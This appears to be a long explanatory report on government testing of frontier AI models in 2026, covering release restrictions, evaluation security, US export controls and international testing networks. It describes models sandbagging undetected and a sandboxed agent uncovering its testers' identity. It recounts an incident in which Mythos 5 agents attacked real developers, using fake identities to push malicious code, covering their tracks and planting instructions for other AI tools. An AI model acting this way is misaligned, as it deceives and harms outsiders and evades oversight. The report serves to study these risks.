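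OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in tests when instructed to, without its monitors detecting it. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting. It cited the model's awareness of tests as one reason.

A test can rule out a dangerous ability only if the model tried, and it can rule out bad behaviour only if the model would act the same way when it thinks the situation is real. Findings of dangerous ability or bad behaviour are more reliable, since a model can't fake an ability it lacks, but a model that suspects a simulation may do things it would avoid on a real network. This could have raised the rate of attacks in the Astra test.

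### Restricted releases and public warnings

The repairs developers made in 2025 show that they act on what testers find. There is much less evidence that testing affects whether or when they release a model.

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to roughly 50 companies and promised not to release it to the public. The UK institute had tested the model before deployment, so its results could have influenced the decision, but neither Anthropic nor the institute has publicly credited the restriction to a government test. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, Anthropic said it restricted the model because it had itself discovered that the model could find thousands of unknown software flaws. Some critics thought the restriction was exaggerated or a publicity move.

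OpenAI also based its decision about GPT-6 Astra on its own work. It investigated the model's hacking ability and concluded that the model met its "Critical" threshold, at which the company requires safeguards even for internal use. OpenAI initially limited internal use and paused work that did not comply with the new rules. It released the model to the public on 3 September with stronger protections.

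The institute spent four days testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, finishing on 13 November, and the model broke into the hardest range in every run. OpenAI launched it within about a week. The institute later said that its results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating. The launch was consistent with OpenAI's policy, which allows the release of a model with this rating if its safeguards are good enough. The Zero Energy result could not show whether they were, because the testers had switched the safeguards off.

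No test by either institute is publicly known to have stopped a release. A company might have delayed a launch in private, and an institute bound by confidentiality might not be able to say so. The developers can also launch without a British test. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the UK institute faced losing access to new models from both companies.

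The tests have had a clearer effect on the British government's warnings. After testing Mythos Preview, the institute urged organisations to install security updates promptly, control access to their systems and keep proper logs. When the institute published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, the NCSC issued its own warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). That warning was addressed to all organisations, not only those with especially sensitive systems.

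OpenAI had already said in September that GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. The institute's test gave the NCSC evidence independent of the company's claim, and an estimate of how little such an attack might cost. British officials could have known this by mid-November, before GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale. Organisations that had to defend themselves received the public warning about two weeks after the launch.

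## Protecting secrets and containing models during a test

When the UK institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, OpenAI was trusting a foreign government with a more dangerous version of the model than the one it sells. The institute was also taking risks. Its test questions can reveal what the British government knows about weapons and cyberattacks, and it had to keep a very capable hacking agent away from real networks, which it had failed to do with other models in July 2026.

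### What each side gives away

A developer that submits an unreleased model shows the testers roughly what it is about to sell, and when. If it also shares the design of its safeguards, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, a leak could help attackers find weaknesses in them. A tester's stolen login could be nearly as damaging because, unlike a customer's, it might give access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests.

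Limiting a model to a few organisations reduces this danger but does not remove it. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a third-party contractor in April 2026. It does not connect the leak to either institute. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing.

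The government's secrets are mostly in its test questions. The AI Security Institute pointed out in 2024 that these can draw on national security information. For example, questions about the hardest steps in making a weapon reveal which steps the government thinks are hardest.

Test questions lose their value if the answers get into a model's training data. Suppose a model can answer 40 of 100 questions, and the next version is no more capable but has memorised the answers to 30 of the 100. It will get those 30 right and about 28 of the other 70, so its score rises from 40 to 58. A leaked jailbreak can make a model look safer than it is, because the developer could block the exact wording the testers used and pass a retest without fixing the underlying weakness.

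*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect the testers' secrets particularly badly. The model usually stays on the developer's servers, which protects the weights, but every question has to pass through those servers. If the testers ran the model on a government computer instead, they could keep their questions private, but the developer would have to trust them with the weights.

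Only some of the protections are documented. Anthropic has disclosed that outside testers use its models through an API. The UK institute runs test agents on isolated virtual computers, can disable its staff's access to the most capable models, and has kept its most sensitive biology findings out of published reports. Both sides presumably also have confidentiality terms, security checks on staff and rules for deleting data. But the American memoranda are unpublished, and it is unclear whether a developer may keep the test questions it receives.

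The secrets can also spread beyond the developer and the institute. Within months of its launch, AISI had partnered with 22 organisations for its evaluations, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. RUSI's researchers found no common framework for granting or withdrawing a tester's access and no standard way to manage passwords and keys, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

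### What an agent learned inside a sandbox

A test agent can itself discover secrets. In an experiment the institute published in April 2026, staff put OpenClaw, an open-source coding agent, in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software safely). They asked it to find out as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. At first they blocked all outside connections except those through internal relays to the language models it needed.

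According to AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, a sandboxed AI agent found the institute's name in network settings and security certificates. It used a username in another setting to find an employee's full name, and it identified the cloud provider from details of the hardware. With a single request, it got the names of more than 1,000 fine-tuned models, which it used to work out an accurate timeline of the institute's research. Staff closed gaps after each round, but the agent repeatedly found new ways to get the same information.

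Because the staff had told the agent to investigate, the experiment shows what an agent can find but not how often one would look unprompted. The finding matters for confidentiality because many of the institute's tests let agents use outside services that the institute doesn't control. An agent could include what it has learned in a request to one of these services, either through its own reasoning or because a web page contained hidden instructions to do so. The research timeline may be the most sensitive item, since it could show a developer or a hostile state which dangers the institute has been studying.

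### The incident of July 2026

On 4 August 2026 the institute disclosed a more serious failure. It had been comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet.

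Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs went outside the task and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs. Mythos 5 clearly stands out, but its runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

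In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a website for sharing and reviewing code. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people, and tried to plant instructions where other AI tools might follow them.

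The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment, which contained it. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were careful. It notified GitHub and other affected parties, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users the agents had contacted.

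The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but by then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days. A general security alert had picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The institute had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran.

The agents used a connection the institute had deliberately given them and did not break out of their sandbox. The institute had accepted the risk of this connection with weaker models and did not reconsider it soon enough. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. This explains only part of the behavior, because agents with correct instructions sometimes did the same.

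The institute presented the discovery as the kind of work it exists to do, "surfacing it in a controlled evaluation" before more capable models spread. The word "controlled" is hard to defend, because agents could deceive strangers for days before anyone at the institute noticed. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies", although the most serious attempts were aimed at individual developers.

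Developers' own testing had similar failures in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered real systems after a misconfiguration gave them internet access. OpenAI reported a similar error at Irregular, its testing contractor.

### Why Mythos 5 attacked real people

Mythos 5's reasoning included the conclusion that "GitHub is genuinely real", according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The model apparently still treated the real developers it targeted as part of the test.

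To investigate this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran the model in simulated copies of the original test, studied its reasoning and questioned it about the limits of its task. Mythos 5 often decided that the people it was targeting were simulated, but the reasons it gave did not support this. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but other companies' models showed similar results.

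The model often attacked even when it could give the right answer about who would get hurt. This makes it less convincing that the model simply mistook real people for simulated ones in July, a mistake that clearer labels might prevent in future. But the findings don't prove that it knowingly attacked real people. The targets in the copies really were simulated, so the model could have reached a correct conclusion for bad reasons. A direct question may also make a model consider something that it ignores while working on a task.

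A person or program that reads a model's reasoning for signs of trouble may accept a bad reason for harmful behaviour, such as the claim that nobody real is involved. If testers accepted that excuse, it could cover almost anything a model did in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

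Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day, 23 October, and found severe overreach and dishonesty (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*). Both analyses found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, but they differ on why newer models behaved better (XenoSpectrum, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*). The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have been more aware that they were being tested.

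### The pause and the new controls

After the incident, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them. It had made all three by 1 October, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Under one change, staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, which was previously the default in cyber tests. The institute also planned finer network controls for its cyber ranges. These controls can, for example, let an agent download software from approved sites but stop it from creating accounts or sending messages. The institute already used them in all its evaluations except the tests of hacking ability, where an agent could do the most damage online.

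The institute also introduced monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test. Test designers must now assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and limit in advance what it could do. Extra checks are meant to ensure that an agent can solve each task by the intended route, which should catch faulty prompts like those in July.

The institute announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work that week, which implies that some tests were still on hold. It described the changes as a first phase. In August it had said that it was checking past tests for similar behaviour and intended to work with METR on an independent review. By 26 October AISI's blog had no separate post reporting the results of either. By mid-November, when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the institute was again running attack tests without cyber safeguards.

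The pause overlapped with Britain's loss of access to new American models in September. The documented cause of that loss is the White House's request to developers.

### Realistic tests and safe ones

The institute had opened the internet connection because real attackers can download tools and look things up, and a test that prevents this may make a model seem less dangerous than it is. Testers can restore much of the realism by copying the necessary tools into the sandbox beforehand or allowing connections only to approved sites. An agent doesn't need to contact strangers to show that it can break into a simulated network, so strict containment should make most tests of hacking ability only slightly less realistic.

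Containment limits a test more when the testers want to know how a model would treat real people, because they can't responsibly let the model reach any. The institute's simulated test of GPT-6 Astra protected outsiders but gave the model a chance to recognise the simulation. Removing clues from the environment may not solve this. After the OpenClaw experiment, the institute warned that an agent can infer from an empty environment that it is in a test.

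Testers cannot safely rely on a model to restrain itself, especially when they have removed its safeguards. AISI (2026) now states that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which the Australian government published in November, similarly warns testers not to rely only on prompts or built-in safeguards. It recommends rehearsing emergency shutdowns and using short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. These would limit the damage from a stolen login or an agent that goes beyond its task.

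A developer faces a similar trade-off in deciding how much access to grant, because the access most useful to a tester would also be most valuable to a thief. The developer can cancel a stolen login within minutes, but it cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights.

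## How the US government came to decide when Britain could test

The UK institute normally uses American models through servers that the developer controls, so the developer can end a test at any time. The US government can therefore stop a British test by persuading or ordering the developer to cut off access, without owning the model or approaching the British government. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of two models. By late September it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had reviewed them.

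### How export law can reach a test

The US government's strongest legal tool is export control, which can require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Commerce Department runs the system through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A new rule for a whole industry takes time, but BIS can immediately require one company to get a licence for certain exports by sending it an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department does not publish these letters and has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

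It is less clear how this law applies to an AI model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, controlling its dangerous outputs, and controlling any access to the running model. Controlling the weights fits the law best, but it would not affect most British testing, because the weights stay on the company's servers while the testers send in questions. Controlling outputs could affect testers more. The rules cover information necessary to develop or use certain restricted items, which arguably includes attack code written by a model, and testers try to get a model to write such code when they measure its hacking ability.

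A ban on all foreign access would stop all British tests, but it has the weakest legal basis. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software from abroad is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

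The UK institute could not avoid such a ban by testing from its San Francisco office. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, so British staff without permanent residence would need a licence there too.

The government can also use its position as a customer to put pressure on a company. Earlier in 2026, it had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company tried to limit how the government used its models, according to *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court that summer. A company in that position has good reason to agree to a government request, even one with no legal force.

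### From first access to an export ban

In early May the White House was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models before they went on sale. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but not the power to block their release.

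The order that President Trump signed on 2 June came close to that option. It told officials to design a voluntary framework for giving the government up to 30 days' access to a developer's "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted, using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers and the government would together choose which "trusted partners" received early access. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) states that this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

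In the order, the 30 days come before release "to other trusted partners", although HSF Kramer describes them as a period before public release. If the UK institute counts as one of those partners, a developer following the framework would show a model to the American government before the British government. The order does not mention foreign testers, so this is only one possible reading, but it closely matches what the White House asked for in September.

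Ten days after signing the order, the administration compelled Anthropic to restrict access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released on 9 June. A letter from the Commerce Department, received at 5:21 pm on 12 June, required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

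The department acted after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein reports the administration's account from its former AI adviser David Sacks, who said that the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic maintained that the method exposed only minor flaws. It later tested several weaker models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that they could find the same flaws.

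British testing did little to protect the model from the US order. The UK institute had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the US institute. Yet Anthropic reported that the US institute's researchers considered both the original and improved safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if the researchers reached that view after the order went out, but neither Kessler nor Anthropic has published the assessment behind it.

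The letter's legal grounds were also questionable. Mayer Brown identifies two: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might help foreign military intelligence. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the second rule applies to a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, whereas the order covered all foreigners. Taken literally, the order applied even to the British officials who had just tested the model. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn it.

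On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 went first to some American organisations while Anthropic worked with the government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones. The UK institute had Mythos 5 by late July, when the institute's test agents used the model to attack real developers.

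Anthropic also promised the US government more access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. American officials would get these models and their safeguards before broad release, with help from Anthropic staff. The company did not promise that American officials would be the only testers, or that others would have to wait.

### Choosing who receives a model

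While the controls were still in force, the White House took a less formal approach with OpenAI. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June, citing a single anonymous source, that two White House offices had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. One of them was the Office of the National Cyber Director, which made the request about British testing three months later. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch.

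OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the company was launching a limited preview "at the request of the US government" instead of its planned open launch. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this made government approval of frontier models a formal practice. It also argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had just happened to Anthropic.

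On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two anonymous people, that the White House was now dictating who received new models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the report as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners who got their strongest cybersecurity models. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* said more cautiously that future launches "could" require such approval. A White House official denied that the government was approving releases and said the companies decided their timing and scope.

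The denial is legally accurate, since the June order created no power to approve releases. It is less convincing as a description of how companies made decisions that summer. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route. Companies would easily have understood that remark as a warning.

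The government and the leading developers agreed on the details of the review at the White House on 4 August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish them, so outsiders could not see which models the review covered or who the trusted partners were. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reported that the review was to apply only to closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. The UK institute can't test these models without the developer's help.

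### Mythos 5.1 and the missing explanation

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the UK institute access beforehand. The Financial Times (FT) reported that comparable American organisations did get access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The FT described this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the UK institute before launch. However, there were complaints in early 2024 that companies were holding models back, and Anthropic was reportedly one of them, though the institute had tested many of its main models since then.

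Anthropic gave no public reason. It announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to reach more partners in the US and abroad. The wording is very similar to what it wrote about Mythos 5 on 30 June. This wording suggests that the US government had a say in who received the model, although a rule about customers need not apply to a government tester.

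There is other evidence that Washington was responsible. A senior American official later told Politico that reviewing models before foreign partners saw them had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Politico also reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the White House's request so far. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) states as fact that a White House order prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1.

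Butcher places the order in September, but a decision to withhold a model released on 1 September must have come by that morning at the latest. He also calls it an order, while the other reports describe a request. The White House may have asked in August and the press learned of it only later. Or Anthropic's experience in June may have led it to act without being asked.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1, and the UK institute had tested Astra before its release. If the American policy already covered every frontier model, either the agencies had finished with Astra in time or OpenAI had not followed the policy. The institute had paused its riskiest hacking tests after its own accident in July, but OpenAI still shared a very capable model with it, which makes it less likely that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the accident.

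Washington's influence is still the most likely explanation for the exclusion. Neither Anthropic nor the White House confirmed this on the record in the September reports, and the published evidence does not show whether Anthropic was responding to a specific request or trying to avoid another dispute.

### The request to hold models back

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) attributed Politico's report to two anonymous sources, a senior American official and a person familiar with the matter.

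The official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the official justified reviewing the models first "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on 25 September. The request is well supported because people in both governments described it, although all of them spoke anonymously. Anthropic would not discuss the request with Politico, OpenAI would not discuss it with Bloomberg, and the White House did not respond to Bloomberg.

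The reports do not give the date of the request, a deadline for the American review, or any penalty for refusing. Kelly connected the request to the models launched on 22 September, but it is unclear whether OpenAI complied. Those models were already on sale when the story appeared, so British staff could no longer test them before release. Staff could still use the models as ordinary customers, but customers don't get versions with the safeguards switched off.

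The request differed in important ways from the administration's two interventions in June.

| Intervention | Legal force | Who had to wait | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Binding order | Foreign nationals; in practice, all users | Department lifted the controls on 30 June |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6, reported 25 June | None | Everyone outside a small approved group | Administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July |
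| Request on British testing, reported 24 September | None reported | The UK institute | Telegraph reported a reversal on 11 October |

OpenAI and Anthropic could lawfully have refused the September request. Had the department sent an "is informed" letter instead, sharing the model without a licence would have exposed the company to penalties. The department had sent such a letter in June, with hours to comply, and Kessler had reminded companies of it in July. No report describes a threat over British testing in particular, but the companies hardly needed one to see what might happen if they refused.

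The official described a "US first" rule, under which the British begin testing after American agencies finish. If such a rule has no deadline, it can become a "US only" rule, under which the British never get the model, without anyone deciding that it should. Britain's situation with Mythos 5.1 was closer to US-only, since more than three weeks after launch American organisations had the model and the UK institute still did not.

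The British government was cautious in public. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model. When the Mythos 5.1 story broke, a Cabinet Office spokesperson avoided criticising Anthropic and pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra. The spokesperson told ITPro that AI risks "do not stop at national borders" and that Britain would go on testing the most advanced models. In private, according to the Financial Times, officials feared that more American AI companies would turn protectionist.

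This restraint was probably sensible. Britain had no legal power to demand the models, and a public quarrel with the White House might have made it harder for the companies to help. The restraint also meant the public learned about the problem from journalists rather than from the British government, whose access was at stake.

### The reversal and who has confirmed it

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give the UK institute early access. Butcher, summarising the Telegraph's account, attributes the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. He writes that the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The September reports had not named Google DeepMind, so either the request was broader than they suggested or the later story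 described Britain's normal arrangements.

Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the reversal, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), so the early accounts all depended on the Telegraph. Better evidence of the reversal came a month later, when the UK institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. The test probably means that either the September request no longer applied in full or American agencies had already finished their review.

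That test confirms that Britain regained access to at least one company's models. It does not show whether Anthropic has also resumed sharing its models before release. It also does not show whether the White House dropped the US-first rule or only agreed to finish its reviews sooner. If the rule remains, Britain could again have to wait the next time American officials are worried about a model.

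The interruption probably lasted longer than the 17 days between the two press reports. Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, 40 days before the Telegraph's story.

Reuters interpreted the reversal as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force had announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Butcher still expected the two governments to clash over regulation. Britain was preparing to use its G20 presidency to seek common international safety standards, while Trump wanted American developers largely to regulate themselves.

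### What a delay costs

British testers can influence a launch only if there is time for the American review, the British test and any repairs before the release date. Suppose a developer has a finished model 30 days before launch, the longest period of government access in the June order. The UK institute's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in November took four days. Anthropic and the government needed about 18 days in June to settle the Fable 5 dispute, including building and checking the new classifier. If a British finding required a repair of that length, the American agencies could have the model to themselves for only eight days:

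30 − 4 − 18 = 8

A small repair needs much less time. OpenAI took no more than one business day to fix the two security flaws that the US institute found in ChatGPT Agent, and on that timetable the US could have sole access to the model for 25 days. But if the US review lasts until launch day, the British test can't lead to changes in the safeguards until people are already using the model, however quick the repair.

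Findings made after launch are still useful because a company can keep updating the filters on a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did when it added its new classifier to Fable 5. Until the company does so, anyone who discovers the same weakness can use it. The company may also be slower to act when a stricter filter would annoy paying customers. Anthropic admitted that its new classifier would do this by blocking more harmless coding requests.

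The British government would also lose the chance to warn the people who defend British networks before the model goes on sale. The US government could reduce this loss by sharing its test results where the companies' contracts allow it, but a summary of those results is a poor substitute for testing the model directly.

Testing one after the other is also a choice, since both institutes had access to the same models before release in 2024, and two teams can send requests to a company's servers at the same time. Even when Britain has access, there is little room for delay. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week of the test, which would not have been long enough for a repair on the scale of Anthropic's in June.

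### Should the home government go first?

The American official's reason deserves to be taken seriously, because a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software endangers anyone who has not yet fixed them. Every additional organisation with early access increases the risk of a leak, as happened when unauthorised users reached an earlier Mythos model through a contractor. Trump's June order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate how such flaws are found and repairs distributed, and it makes some sense to let that work begin before more people can use the model.

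This argument supports a short delay for a few models, but not reviewing every frontier model first, as the official described, because the June order itself set a threshold to identify models with advanced hacking abilities. It also does not justify making British testers wait while private American companies use the model. The software that needs repairing is largely the same in both countries, so a skilled British team might find flaws the Americans had missed.

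After the institute's accident with Mythos 5 in July, American officials could reasonably have wanted to see better controls before agreeing to another such test. But no published account attributes this concern to them, and American developers had made similar mistakes in their own tests.

Others defend the American position on grounds of power. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation in London, thinks that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of testers could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called the Mythos 5.1 exclusion "just the start of what is to come" and any British strategy that relies on the testing institute for more than two years "unserious". His forecast looked more accurate in September than in November. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain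 might get earlier access if it restricted online speech less. His suggestion illustrates how a government could use access as a bargaining chip in disputes unrelated to whether a model is safe to share.

The main technical argument against making Britain wait is that the UK institute is good at testing models. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 exclusion a "worrying precedent" and judged that the institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, a US-first rule gives the few days available before launch to the institute with less capacity.

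The rule may also harm American interests. Sacks warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that restricting access to American models would undercut Trump's strategy for winning the global AI race, although he had defended the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier. Kerry argued in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (2026) that the June ban damaged the administration's plan to export American AI just as other countries were looking for alternatives. Both were discussing customers, but a foreign government that can't examine a model before launch has a further reason to hesitate before building public services on it.

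Unpredictability makes all of this worse. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, called the administration's approach volatile and warned that it undercut global safety and governance. If a published rule gave American agencies, say, the first week with a model and then let British testers in, the UK institute could use that week to prepare its tests and agree a date with the developer. But the White House has chosen not to publish the terms of its framework, and the institute cannot plan around a request that its staff may hear about from a newspaper.

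## Testing by other governments and testing without the developer's consent

Like Britain, any country without a leading AI developer has to work out how to examine models that foreign companies control. Its government can learn from another country's testers, ask the developer for access, require access by law, or test models that are already public. Britain has used all of these methods except legal requirements, which the European Union has used.

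### What institutes share with one another

The UK institute's test of Mythos Preview in April 2026 attracted attention abroad. Later that month, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from the institute and that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

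Britain signed a memorandum with Australia in Canberra on 25 May. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists three aims: sharing information on new capabilities and risks, doing joint research, and supporting the international network of institutes. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the two institutes may exchange staff. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, so it probably has more to gain at first.

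A joint statement with Germany followed on 30 June, three weeks after Germany's National Security Council decided to create an institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). In the *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, published by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, the two countries plan to share best practice on evaluation, align their research priorities and exchange expertise. They also acknowledge the powers that EU law gives to the European Commission's AI Office. Because the Commission supervises the developers of the most advanced models, Germany can't offer Britain a separate legal route to those models.

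Neither of these published texts provides for sharing an unreleased model. The UK institute could hardly promise this, since it normally accesses American models through the developer's servers and has no copy to share. It could tell its partners what it found, as far as its confidentiality terms allow, which would give their defenders some warning.

The wider group is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Some pairs of countries also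 cooperate through the network. The UK government's *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership*, for instance, commits the British and Japanese institutes to work together through the network on the science of evaluation.

### A joint exercise with anonymous models

The network's members have tested models together, mainly to compare their methods. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* described their third exercise, the largest up to then, in July 2025. Participants came from eight countries and the European Commission. The United States belongs to the network but was not listed as a participant.

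Singapore led the part of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two models about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools, in nine languages including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used two other models to judge whether the agents had behaved safely, and people who worked in each language checked the judgements.

The agents did badly, passing about 40% of the tasks in English. The better of the two models reached about 57% in its best language. The agents were slightly safer in English on average, but not for every model or type of risk. A few combinations of model and risk had pass rates of 60% to 70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise in which models only had to hold a conversation. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model that is safe in conversation may be less safe once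 it has tools.

The automatic judges disagreed with the human checkers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. This matters for a small institute that might use a model to save money on marking. If every disagreement had been a case of leniency, an agent that the human checkers passed 40% of the time would have scored 63% with the judge that had the 23% disagreement rate.

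In the part on hacking, which Britain led, the British, Australian and EU testers ran two open-source models on public challenges. They started from the same settings, with ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then varied one setting at a time. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Bugs in the virtual computers affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, and may have caused some of those failures.

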